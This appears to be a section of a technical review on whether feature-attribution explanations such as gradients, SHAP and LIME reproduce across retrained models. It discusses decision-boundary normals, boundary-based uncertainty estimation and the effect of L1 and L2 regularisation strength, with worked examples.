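### Predictions, gradients and boundaries in six trained networks

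Brunet and colleagues looked for the same separation in trained networks, using an artificial dataset with only two features so they could map the whole input space. They trained 200 small networks that differed only in the random seed and kept the best six (3 percent), which had validation accuracies between 93.3 and 93.6 percent. At each point they measured how much the six predictions disagreed and how similar the gradients were, using the average cosine similarity over pairs of networks.

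They measure disagreement between models by epistemic uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two models both predict a probability of 0.5, it is zero, because their predictions are identical. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.37. It therefore measures how much the models differ, not how close the case is to the boundary.

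The networks' predictions disagreed more towards regions with little data, but the amount of disagreement was a poor indicator of how much their gradients differed. Brunet and colleagues single out one point where the predictions nearly matched but the gradients pointed in very different directions. In some networks, the nearest point on the decision boundary also moved considerably.

A prediction, its gradient and the nearest boundary point can therefore change separately. The reverse case is easy to construct by adding a constant to a logit, which changes the prediction and moves the boundary but leaves every gradient the same. The experiment shows that ordinary retraining can produce the pattern in the ripple example, but six networks on one artificial dataset are not enough to show how often each case arises.

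### Boundary normals as explanations

If the labels determine the decision boundary, an explanation could use the normal to that boundary instead of the gradient at the input. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) develops this idea for image classifiers.

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, and the gradient at every input is normal to it, so the boundary's shape does not change the explanation from one input to another. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is linear only within regions. Each region has flat sides and contains the inputs that turn the same units on and off. The gradient is constant within a region, and it is normal to any part of the boundary that passes through that region. If the boundary lies elsewhere, the gradient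 is normal to the flat boundary that would result from extending the region's linear logit function beyond the region, and the actual boundary may have a different direction.

Wang and colleagues bound the difference. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around the input $x$, and that $x'$ is the nearest point on the boundary. Then

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

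In the first ripple example, $\lambda$ is 10, so an input 0.05 from the boundary has a gradient within 0.5 of the normal vector. With the smaller ripples, $\lambda$ is 100 and the bound is 5, which is too loose to be useful for gradients of length at most 1.41. Being close to the boundary makes the gradient a good guide to the normal only if the gradient also changes slowly.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, for networks with one layer, smoothing the model with Gaussian noise brings the gradient closer to the normal. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. They recommend SmoothGrad when finding the boundary would take too long.

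They propose two explanation methods based on the boundary:

- The boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at the nearest boundary point.
- Boundary-based integrated gradients use that point as the baseline, so the path runs from the boundary to the input instead of from a black image.

Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally intractable for large networks, so Wang and colleagues run several adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the input that alters its label, and keep the closest result as an approximation. With more than two classes, the normal to the boundary is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, but the boundary-based saliency map uses the gradient of one score, which need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

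On ImageNet, the average distance between the ordinary and the boundary-based saliency map was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such networks tend to have smoother boundaries, but part of the drop could come from shorter gradients, because the distance depends on length as well as direction. Across images, closer agreement between the two maps correlated with better scores on two of four measures of how well the saliency map located the object, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. The correlations for the other two measures were 0.07 and −0.19.

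These experiments use fixed models, so they do not test whether boundary normals reproduce after retraining. The ripple example gives a reason to expect that normals would reproduce better than gradients. For the input $(0, 0.5)$, the gradients of the two models are at right angles, while the normals at the nearest boundary points are proportional to $(-0.31, 1)$ and $(0.31, 1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. With the smaller ripples, the similarity between the normals rises to 0.998, because the nearest boundary point is close to the crest of a ripple, where the boundary is almost level.

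However, the nearest boundary point can change abruptly. The input $(-0.157, 0.5)$ lies midway between two crests of the first model's boundary. Its two nearest boundary points are equally far away, and their normals are proportional to $(0.6, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 1)$. A tiny change in the boundary determines which point the explanation uses, and therefore whether feature 1 counts for or against the prediction.

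Decision trees are a harder case for boundary normals because each split uses one feature. Every flat piece of the boundary is therefore perpendicular to one axis, and its normal assigns all the attribution to that axis's feature. A tree can approximate the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ with an arbitrarily fine staircase and agree with a linear model on nearly every label, but each of its normals is still 45 degrees from the linear model's. Thackshanaramana points out that an applicant's route to approval can also differ between a tree and a linear model that classify the applicant identically.

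### The nearest boundary point and LIME

The nearest point on the decision boundary affects an explanation even when the method does not search for it. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran LIME repeatedly on fixed models and found that this point influenced the explanation more than any other part of the boundary. LIME's random variants of the input cross the boundary most often where it is closest, and the change in output there determines much of the fitted slope.

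When several boundary points are almost equally near the input, each run can sample a different mix of them, and the boundary around them can have different normals. Madaan and colleagues therefore predict a stable explanation when the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5 percent further away than the nearest. They tested this rule with LIME and Kernel SHAP on 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets, one about diabetes and one artificial.

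They report that 89.2 percent of the inputs the rule predicted to be stable were stable (precision), and that the rule found 95.1 percent of the stable inputs (recall). However, averaging the results they list for the four combinations of dataset and method gives about 92 percent precision and 91 percent recall. Recall was lowest, at 77 percent, for Kernel SHAP on the artificial data. They also chose the cutoff for counting an explanation as stable separately for each dataset, after looking at the results, and one cutoff was ten times the other.

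The rule also depends on what counts as a separate boundary point. A flat boundary has one nearest point, but the points beside it are almost as close. On the diabetes data, the search found an average of 3.67 boundary points within 5 percent of the nearest distance for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Models with higher average counts tended to have noisier explanations (correlation 0.84).

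All of this variation comes from the explainer. A complicated boundary can still come out the same in every training run. The support vector machine had the noisiest LIME explanations of the models Madaan and colleagues compared, but support vector machines reproduced best in the study by Watson and colleagues.

### Estimating uncertainty from the boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) uses the shape of the decision boundary to estimate how far to trust an explanation. Its method, GPEC, works with any classifier and any attribution method. It assumes that an explanation predicts the explanations of nearby inputs well when the boundary around them is simple, and poorly when the boundary is complicated.

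1. GPEC samples points $m_1, \dots, m_J$ on the decision boundary of the trained model.
2. It estimates the distance $d_{\text{geo}}$ between each pair of points along the boundary. On a flat boundary this is the straight-line distance, and bends make it longer. The similarity of two boundary points is $\exp(-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}})$, where $\lambda$ is now a setting that controls how fast similarity falls with distance.
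3. For each input $x$, it gives boundary point $m_i$ a weight $w_i(x)$ proportional to $\exp(-\rho\lVert x - m_i\rVert^2)$, so that nearby points count most. The setting $\rho$ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. It defines the similarity of two inputs as the weighted average similarity of their boundary points:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{i,j} w_i(x)\,w_j(x')\,\exp\bigl(-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m_i, m_j)\bigr)$$

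5. It explains a set of training inputs and fits a Gaussian process, a regression method that also gives the variance of each prediction. The uncertainty of the explanation at a new input $x^*$ is that variance:

$$V(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between $x^*$ and the training inputs, $K$ contains the similarities among the training inputs, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of the explainer noise in each training explanation. Hill and colleagues estimate that noise by repeating the explanation.

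With a single training input and similarities scaled so that each input has similarity 1 to itself, the uncertainty is $1 - k^2/(1 + \sigma^2)$, where $k$ is the similarity between the training input and the input being explained, and $\sigma^2$ is the explainer noise. If the similarity is 0.9 and there is no noise, the uncertainty is 0.19. If a complicated boundary lowers the similarity to 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 0.75. If the similarity stays at 0.9 but the noise is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.26.

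Hill and colleagues proved that bending part of a piecewise flat boundary lowers the similarity between inputs. They also tested their method, GPEC, on the artificial boundary $x_2 = 2\cos(10/x_1)$, which oscillates faster as $x_1$ approaches zero. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest for $x_1$ between −4 and 4, where the boundary is most complicated. Three methods that estimate only the error of the explainer did not detect this region.

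A second test used models simplified by a penalty, on the number of leaves for boosted trees and on the squared weights for neural networks. The models are boosted trees for the first three datasets in the table, which are tabular, and neural networks for the other two, which contain images. BayesSHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates its own sampling error.

| Dataset | GPEC, no penalty | GPEC, largest penalty | BayesSHAP, no penalty | BayesSHAP, largest penalty |
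|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 | 1.158 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Online Shoppers | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| German Credit | 2.665 | 0.250 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.236 | 0.078 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.378 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

GPEC's estimate fell on all five datasets. BayesSHAP's estimate barely changed on the tabular data, but on the images it fell by about the same proportion as GPEC's. Hill and colleagues suggest that the penalty also made the explanations for those images more stable. On a third set of images, CIFAR-10, GPEC's estimate fell only from 0.029 to 0.028.

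Once set up, GPEC took 0.11 seconds to estimate the uncertainty of 100 explanations on the Census data, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. Those figures leave out the time needed to sample the decision boundary. Hill and colleagues name this sampling time as the main limitation, because faster sampling can make the result less accurate.

A more basic limitation is that the attribution scores affect GPEC's variance formula only through the explainer noise. For an attribution method without random sampling, GPEC therefore gives every feature the same uncertainty, and that uncertainty does not depend on whether the explanations of neighbouring inputs agree. The main experiments show that the estimate follows the complexity of the boundary, as it is designed to, but not that explanations with high estimated uncertainty are less accurate.

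Both ripple sizes make the boundary about 22 percent longer than a straight line, so with exact distances GPEC would treat them as almost equally complicated over distances much longer than a ripple. This suits gradients, which vary equally in both cases. But the smaller ripple changes SHAP values by a tenth as much as the larger one, so the same warning would be too strong for them.

GPEC also describes a single trained model. Hill and colleagues did not retrain any model to test whether GPEC's estimates predict the disagreement between retrained models, though a developer could make that comparison.

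### Are inputs near the boundary the unstable ones?

An input's distance from the decision boundary is a separate property from the curvature of the boundary nearby and the density of the training data around the input. The natural assumption that explanations are least stable near the boundary mixes up all three.

#### Distance

Much of the evidence on distance from the decision boundary concerns explainer noise. Madaan and colleagues found that LIME explanations were noisier at the nearest boundary point than at the original input in about 94 percent of cases. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated SHAP explanations usually differed more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones, with the exceptions noted earlier.

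Scale could account for part of that difference. Hwang and colleagues explain probabilities, whose slope contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, so the same small change in the logit changes the probability about 2.8 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.9. This scaling does not affect rankings, but Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings can be less stable for confident predictions, because their attributions can be small and close together, so that slight changes reorder the features.

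Studies of retrained models give less support to the assumption. If two models assign identical labels, Black and colleagues' theorem implies that their gradients must point the same way at the boundary and can differ freely further away, which is the opposite of what is usually assumed. In the ripple example, distance from the boundary makes no difference because the gradients depend only on $x_1$. In the retraining studies described earlier, neither the models' confidence on images nor their agreement about credit risk reliably indicated a reproducible explanation, but both are only indirect guides to distance from the boundary.

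For images, distance to the boundary may not distinguish inputs well. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the boundary around 100 correctly classified test images. For each image, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so the boundary was close to a typical image in many directions. If Madaan and colleagues' rule applies to images, which they did not test, most images would have several almost equally near boundary points.

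#### Curvature

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, which is how quickly the normal turns as one moves along the boundary. A boundary in many dimensions has a separate curvature, called a principal curvature, for each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their measurements were consistent across random seeds, architectures and accuracy levels, but adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

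Explanations may fail to reproduce despite this consistency. The two ripple models have exactly the same distribution of curvatures, but their gradients have opposite signs for feature 1. Paiton and colleagues compared summary measurements of the boundaries, not the normals at matching points, and did not measure attributions.

High curvature makes an explanation sensitive to small changes in the input. Moving $x_1$ by 0.01 from the crest of a ripple turns the gradient by about 6 degrees for the larger ripple and 40 degrees for the smaller one. But at $x_1 = 0$, retraining turns the gradient by 90 degrees for both ripples.

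The same distinction applies to mathematical guarantees about smooth models. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) bounds how much an explanation can change between two inputs, using the curvature of the network's activation function and the size of its weights. For a single unit $H(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so between inputs $x$ and $x'$ it changes by at most

$$\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

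The bound does not limit how far retraining can change the direction of $w$.

#### Density of data

The evidence on training-data density comes from retraining, but only from Brunet and colleagues' six networks. If the pattern in those networks holds more widely, an applicant who resembles many others in the training data is likely to get a similar prediction from each model, but not necessarily a similar gradient.

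SHAP adds another complication because it evaluates the model on inputs that mix the applicant's features with those of background records. Suppose income and credit limit are strongly correlated, and an applicant has a high value of both. To calculate the contribution of income, SHAP may combine the applicant's high income with a very low credit limit from another record. Few real applicants have that combination, so the training data hardly constrain the model's output there. Two models can therefore give a typical applicant almost the same score but different SHAP values, because their outputs differ on these unusual combinations.

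## How the choice of regularisation strength changes the explanation

Regularisation strength raises two separate questions about reproducibility: whether training runs at a fixed strength give the same explanation, and whether the explanation changes when a developer chooses a different strength. Ten runs at each of two strengths could agree perfectly within each group and still give a different explanation at each strength.

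In L2-regularised logistic regression, where the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the random seed has no effect on the trained model. The penalty makes the training loss strictly convex, so there is only one best set of weights for given data and a given strength, and a solver that converges will find it from any starting point. With exact SHAP values on a fixed background, any difference between two explanations of the same applicant must come from the data or the settings. Neural networks have many near-optimal solutions, so their explanations vary with the seed as well as with the regularisation strength.

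### How far one weight can move

Brunet and colleagues worked out how far a weight in ridge regression can move from its best value before the loss rises by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The loss is the mean squared error plus the regularisation strength $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose that the features are centred and uncorrelated. Take one feature with variance $v$, and let $b$ be its best weight without a penalty. The part of the loss that depends on its weight $w$ is

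$$v(w-b)^2 + \lambda w^2 = (v+\lambda)\Bigl(w - \frac{v}{v+\lambda}\,b\Bigr)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The best penalised weight is therefore $w^* = vb/(v+\lambda)$, and moving a distance $\delta$ from it raises the loss by $(v+\lambda)\delta^2$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the range

$$|w - w^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{v+\lambda}}$$

For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $v = 1$ and $b = 0.15$:

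| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| Largest move within the tolerance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Range | 0.05 to 0.25 | −0.0125 to 0.0875 |

The penalty halves the width of the range, but it divides the best weight by four, so the range now includes zero. Some models within the tolerance therefore reverse the sign of this feature's SHAP value for every applicant. In this example, all models within the tolerance agree on the sign only when $\lambda$ is below $v^2b^2/\varepsilon - v = 1.25$.

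The range is centred on the ordinary least-squares solution only when there is no penalty, although Brunet and colleagues describe it as centred there. If the centre stayed at 0.15, the range at $\lambda = 3$ would be 0.10 to 0.20, and a stronger penalty would wrongly appear to make the sign more certain.

The tolerance of 0.01 here applies to the penalised loss, not to prediction error alone. At $\lambda = 3$, even the best weight has a mean squared error about 0.013 above the minimum. A developer who applied the tolerance only to the squared error would reject that model, and every remaining model would have a positive weight.

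The range also covers every nearly optimal model, whereas ridge training returns only the optimum. That optimum changes with the data sample, but for uncorrelated features the penalised weight is always the unpenalised weight times the positive factor $v/(v+\lambda)$. The penalty therefore does not change how often the weight's sign differs between samples.

### Two correlated features

Now take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, both uncorrelated with the rest. Ridge regression shrinks the sum and the difference of their weights separately. The factor is still $v/(v+\lambda)$, with $v = 1 + 0.95$ for the sum and $v = 1 - 0.95$ for the difference. At $\lambda = 0.5$ these factors are

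$$\frac{1.95}{1.95+0.5} \approx 0.80, \qquad \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.5} \approx 0.09$$

The penalty keeps about 80 percent of the features' common effect but only 9 percent of the difference between them.

Suppose two data samples give the unpenalised weights (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3). A gap of this size is typical with about 100 training records and noise of variance 1. The table shows how these weights change under the squared penalty and under an L1 penalty, which applies to the absolute values of the weights.

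| Penalty | Sample A | Sample B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.3, 0.7) | (0.7, 1.3) | 0.83 |
| L2, $\lambda = 0.5$ | (0.82, 0.77) | (0.77, 0.82) | 0.998 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.78$ | (1.1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.1) | 0.75 |
| L1, $\lambda = 2.73$ | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 0 |

With the L2 penalty, the two gradient explanations are almost identical by cosine similarity, but the features still rank in opposite orders in the two samples. The penalty cannot change the order for any such pair, because feature 1 has the larger absolute weight exactly when $(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 + w_2)$ is positive, and the penalty multiplies both brackets by positive numbers. The flip rate of the two weights over data samples is therefore the same as without a penalty. The penalty greatly improves reproducibility as measured by cosine similarity, but not as measured by the order of the weights.

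An L2 penalty can stabilise an individual explanation more than the global ranking. For an applicant with the values 1 and 1.2, the unpenalised SHAP values are (1.3, 0.84) in sample A and (0.7, 1.56) in sample B, so the main reason changes from feature 1 to feature 2. With the penalty they are (0.82, 0.92) and (0.77, 0.99), and feature 2 is the main reason in both samples, because the weights are now nearly equal and the applicant's values determine the order. If the two features are equally spread, the global attributions still follow the weights, so the global ranking still changes between samples. The main reason also still changes for an applicant with equal values for both features.

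#### A change of strength can reverse a sign

Changing the strength can also reverse the sign of a feature's attribution while the data stay the same. For example, if the unpenalised weights are (1, −0.3) and the correlation is again 0.95, a strength of only 0.1 changes the weights to (0.55, 0.12) and raises the mean squared error by 0.02. If the outcome is the risk of default, an above-average value of feature 2 counts in an applicant's favour in the unpenalised model but against the applicant in the penalised one.

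Feature 2 has a negative weight when feature 1 is held constant, but on its own it correlates positively with the outcome because it usually rises with feature 1. The unpenalised model uses feature 2 to correct feature 1, while the penalised model gives both features positive weights. As $\lambda$ grows, ridge weights become proportional to each feature's own covariance with the outcome, whatever the other features are.

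### L1 penalties

The L1 penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. While both weights are positive, moving some weight from one feature to the other leaves that sum unchanged, so the penalty doesn't reduce the difference between them. It subtracts the same amount, $\lambda/(2(1+\rho))$, from each weight until the smaller one reaches zero.

In the table, an L1 strength of 0.78 keeps 80 percent of the common effect, as the L2 penalty does, but it makes the explanations from the two samples less similar than they were without any penalty. At 2.73, the model fitted to each sample keeps only one of the features, and the two explanations have nothing in common. A reason could then be missing from an applicant's explanation, because a feature with zero weight has a SHAP value of zero when the method fills in missing features independently.

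Caraker and colleagues state that for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, the ratio of credit between correlated features is infinite at any positive correlation. In this example, the ratio becomes infinite only when the penalty strength reaches 2.73. L1 tends to keep only one of two correlated features, but a weak penalty can keep both.

The L1 and L2 penalties also differ when two columns are identical. The L1 penalty is the same for every division of a positive total weight between the columns, so details of the solver can determine the explanation. The L2 penalty is smallest only when the weight is divided equally.

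### Explanations at 100 regularisation strengths

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, tracked aggregated explanations across a range of L2 regularisation strengths. The October version of the paper, titled *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, uses logistic regression to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in 100 different ways and trained a model at each of 100 strengths on each split, which gave 10,000 models. The paper reports each strength as its inverse, $C$, so a low $C$ means a strong penalty. $C$ ranged from 0.001 to 1,000.

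Within a split, only $C$ varied. Bensmail refitted all 10,000 models to rule out unfinished training as a cause, and none needed more than 70 of the 1,000 solver steps allowed.

Each explanation is a signed average over 200 held-out patients rather than an explanation for a single patient. These patients were hard for a separate random forest to classify, and every model in a split uses the same 200. The explanations resemble class-level attributions, except that the 200 patients can come from both classes.

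A clustering algorithm divided the LIME explanations in each split into a strongly and a weakly penalised group, with the cut at a median $C$ of 0.081. Mean accuracy differed by 0.21 percentage points between the groups. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised group in 73 of the 100 splits, but never in that of the weakly penalised group. CCK was in the strongly penalised group's top 50 in 2 splits and the weakly penalised group's in 87. Other genes, such as MMP13, were in the top 50 of both groups in every split. The top-50 lists from the two ends of the range of $C$ had a Jaccard index of 0.505, so they shared about two thirds of their genes.

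The two groups are the ends of a gradual change, not separate kinds of explanation. With LIME, 88 percent of the change occurred below $C = 1$, the default in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. SHAP explanations, which have no sampling noise for these models, followed the same gradual pattern.

#### How equal was the accuracy?

Bensmail counts models as equally accurate if they are within one percentage point of each other, which is lenient when the average error rate is only 1.6 percent. The gap of 0.21 points is about an eighth of that error rate, and the strongly penalised group was ahead in 96 of 100 splits. Accuracy is therefore a small but consistent reason to prefer a strong penalty. For $C$ between 0.04 and 0.16, the gap fell to 0.055 points, but models that close together on the regularisation path also have more similar explanations.

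#### Agreement between data splits

The strongest penalties also gave the most consistent rankings across splits. For $C$ up to 0.016, 45 genes were in the top 50 in at least 70 splits, compared with 30 genes for $C$ above 0.081. With SHAP the figures were 35 and 27. The splits share many training patients, so entirely new data would probably produce less agreement in both ranges of $C$. The penalty cannot change the order of the features in the two-feature result, but it can reorder 1,000 correlated genes because it shrinks many combinations of them by different amounts.

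#### The role of correlated genes

Correlation between genes probably accounts for much of the change along the path. In a smaller experiment, Bensmail compressed the genes into 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations that capture as much variance as possible. The average cosine similarity between explanations rose from 0.93 to 0.99. The two-feature example predicts this, since a penalty mostly affects low-variance combinations and the compression discards them. But Bensmail points out that an explanation with 50 components could be more consistent just because it has fewer parts.

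The genes most specific to each group also fit the ridge calculation. Of the 12 genes most specific to the strongly penalised group, ten differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most of the 30 collection sites checked, compared with only five of the 12 most specific to the weakly penalised group. This would be expected if strong penalties favour features that indicate the outcome by themselves.

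An earlier version of the paper, from January, reported that varying the regularisation strength split explanations into groups even when the features were uncorrelated. That result may be an artefact of the method. For standardised, uncorrelated features, a ridge penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, which changes the length of the explanation but not its direction. The January version subtracted the average explanation before scaling each one to unit length. Subtracting the average makes longer and shorter copies of the same explanation point in opposite directions, so they look like two groups. The October version compares the explanations without subtracting the average.

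### Evidence on single predictions

The gene results give some information about individual patients. In a linear model, a gene's SHAP values are proportional to its weight, so changing the regularisation strength multiplies every patient's value for that gene by the same factor. However, the ranking of genes for each patient also depends on how active the genes are in that patient, and Bensmail did not measure how often these individual rankings changed.

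Brunet and colleagues measured individual explanations in their credit and insurance study, and found that feature attributions changed sign far more often between training recipes than between random seeds. But the recipes also differed in model class, other hyperparameters and training split, so the result does not isolate the effect of regularisation.

#### Why similar scores do not settle the matter

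In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove bounds on how much explanations such as SHAP can differ between two models, including models trained with different regularisation strengths. If the explanation method fills in missing features consistently with the known ones, the bounds depend only on how much the models' outputs differ on realistic inputs. If it fills them in independently of the known ones, which is more common, the bounds also depend on differences on unrealistic combinations of features.

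In the sign-reversal example, the weights (1, −0.3) and (0.55, 0.12) give an applicant with the values (1, 1) almost the same score, 0.70 and 0.67. For the values (1, −1), which are very unlikely at a correlation of 0.95, the scores are 1.30 and 0.43. A test set would contain hardly any such cases, but SHAP can create them when it combines an applicant's values with background records.

#### Weight decay and dropout in neural networks

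Common regularisers for neural networks include dropout and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) used 30,000 small image networks from an existing collection, all trained with the same seed but differing in L2 strength, dropout rate, optimiser, learning rate and several other settings. For each setting, the researchers compared the predictions and attribution maps that networks with different values of it produced for the same image.

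All the settings had effects of similar size. Changing a setting altered predictions less among the most accurate networks than among poor ones, but for most explanation methods the maps for individual predictions varied about as much in both groups.

The experiment by Karimi and colleagues is the most relevant large one on networks, but it leaves the effect of regularisation strength uncertain. They give no separate numerical estimate for L2 or dropout. The networks' settings were drawn at random, so two networks with different L2 strengths usually differed in other ways too, which may be why every setting seemed to matter about equally. With only one seed, it is impossible to tell whether a change of strength matters more than ordinary retraining. The researchers also set negative attributions to zero, which hides sign reversals. The networks were weak on harder images, and on CIFAR-10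 the top 1 percent had accuracies between 50 and 57 percent.

Other studies of weight decay and dropout measure different properties:

- *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tests whether someone can manipulate an explanation by altering the input. Weight decay between 0.00005 and 0.005 made this harder at comparable accuracy, and accuracy fell sharply above 0.01. Its model stays fixed while the input changes, so the result concerns input sensitivity.
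- *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) tests whether the highlighted parts of a time series matter to the model. By one of its two measures, light dropout gave better explanations than L1 or L2 penalties on every dataset, although the models were about equally accurate. Explanations can become more faithful to each model without agreeing better between models.

None of these studies trains networks with several seeds at each of several regularisation strengths and compares their explanations of the same inputs, so it is unknown how much weight decay or dropout improves the reproducibility of individual explanations, or whether either does so consistently. Results for ridge regression are a poor substitute because ridge regression penalises each feature's weight directly, while a network's weight decay acts on weights in many layers.

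### Choosing and reporting a strength

A developer should first check whether the strengths are equally good. Two strengths can have similar accuracy but give different predicted probabilities, because a regularisation penalty can shrink the logits without changing many labels. A lender that uses those probabilities to set interest rates should also compare the log loss, which is higher when a model assigns low probabilities to what actually happened. If the same strength does best on nearly every data split, the developer has a reason to choose it even when the margin is small.

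If several strengths remain, the developer can explain the same inputs using the weakest, the strongest and a few in between. Reasons that keep their sign and a high rank at all these strengths do not depend on the choice. For other reasons, the applicant's letter or the model's documentation can state which strength produced them. Averaging the explanations over a grid of strengths would make the result depend on which strengths the grid includes.

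Agreement between runs is not a good enough criterion by itself for choosing the regularisation strength. A strong enough penalty makes every weight almost zero, so the distance between any two explanations also approaches zero, even if they rank the features differently. The developer should compare rankings, signs, or vectors scaled to the same length.

A reasonable rule for L2 is to take the strongest penalty whose validation loss is within a tolerance fixed in advance. This limits the arbitrary division of credit between correlated features, and the strongest penalties gave the most consistent gene rankings. However, a stronger penalty also moves a feature's attribution towards that feature's own association with the outcome, which can reverse the attribution's sign. The rule is unsuitable for L1, where a stronger penalty is more likely to drop one of two correlated features.

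Keeping the chosen strength when retraining on similar data is usually better than searching for a new one. Scikit-learn's default search for logistic regression tries ten values of $C$, each about eight times the one before. In Bensmail's experiment, $C \approx 0.046$ was on the strongly penalised side in 95 splits and the next value, $C \approx 0.36$, in none. A small change in validation scores could therefore move a retrained model from one side to the other. Bensmail did not measure how often this happens in practice.

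For neural networks, the developer needs several seeds at each strength. Let $D(\lambda, \lambda')$ be the average squared distance between explanations of the same input from separately seeded runs, one at each strength. The squared distance between the average explanations at the two strengths is then

$$D(\lambda,\lambda') - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D(\lambda,\lambda) + D(\lambda',\lambda')\bigr)$$

Suppose runs that differ only in their seed differ by 0.10 at one regularisation strength and 0.06 at the other, an average of 0.08. If runs at different strengths differ by 0.20, the seeds account for 0.08 of that difference and the change of strength for the remaining 0.12.

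A strength such as "0.5" means little without further details. The documentation should include:

- The type of penalty, and whether the number is the strength or its inverse.
- Whether the loss is a sum or an average over records. Scikit-learn's $C$ multiplies a sum, so retraining on twice as many records with the same $C$ halves the penalty relative to the average loss.
- How the features were scaled. Suppose that two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and typical attributions of 0.5 and 0.6 without a penalty. A ridge strength of 0.5 reduces these attributions to 0.33 and 0.20, which reverses their order. If both features had a standard deviation of 1, the attributions would be 0.33 and 0.40, and the order would stay the same.
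- The strengths tried, their validation scores and the rule for choosing among them.
- Which of the reported reasons changed rank or sign at other acceptable strengths.

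## Training models whose explanations vary less

Weight penalties affect a network's explanations only indirectly. Other methods change the architecture, limit how sharply the output responds to the input, or smooth the explanation afterwards. Researchers have compared separately trained models to test the effects of network width and depth, 1-Lipschitz networks and Gaussian smoothing. Much of the evidence for adversarial training, curvature penalties and penalties on local explanations comes from changing the input to a single trained model, which measures sensitivity to the input rather than variation between trained models.

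### When smoothness makes two models agree

A smooth model has no narrow ripples, so two smooth models with similar outputs all around an input must also have similar gradients there. Suppose that the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$ near the input, and that each model's gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Let $g$ be the length of the difference between the two gradients at the input. Moving a distance $t$ in the direction of that difference raises the gap between the outputs by at least $gt - \lambda t^2$, and moving the same distance the opposite way lowers it by at least as much. The gap always lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so $2(gt - \lambda t^2) \le 2\delta$. The tightest bound comes from $t = \sqrt{\delta/\lambda}$:

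$$g \le 2\sqrt{\delta\lambda}$$

For the larger ripples in the earlier example, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10$. The bound is 2.8, and the gradients at $x_1 = 0$ differ by 2. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 and the outputs still agreed to within 0.2, the gradients could differ by at most 0.28.

Smoothness does not guarantee that two models will have similar explanations if their outputs disagree. The earlier linear models with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ are both smooth, but their outputs move apart as one feature rises and the other falls. Changing the input to one model tests its smoothness but does not show whether a second training run would produce similar outputs. Ye and Farnia (2024) make the same distinction in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, noting that stability across training sets does not imply robustness to adversarial changes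 in the input.

### Width, depth and linearity

Woerl and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by training 20 networks of each design on pictures of clothing. The designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, with or without ReLU units and max-pooling. The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters and was lower in deeper networks. The researchers attribute the benefit of using more filters to averaging over many paths through the network.

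At that rate, doubling the ratio takes four times as many filters. If the same rule held for the ResNet18 networks, quadrupling the filters would raise the ratio from 0.59 to 1.18, and the cosine similarity between two runs from about 0.26 to 0.58. It would also multiply the number of weights by about 16, because each filter has weights for every channel of the layer before it.

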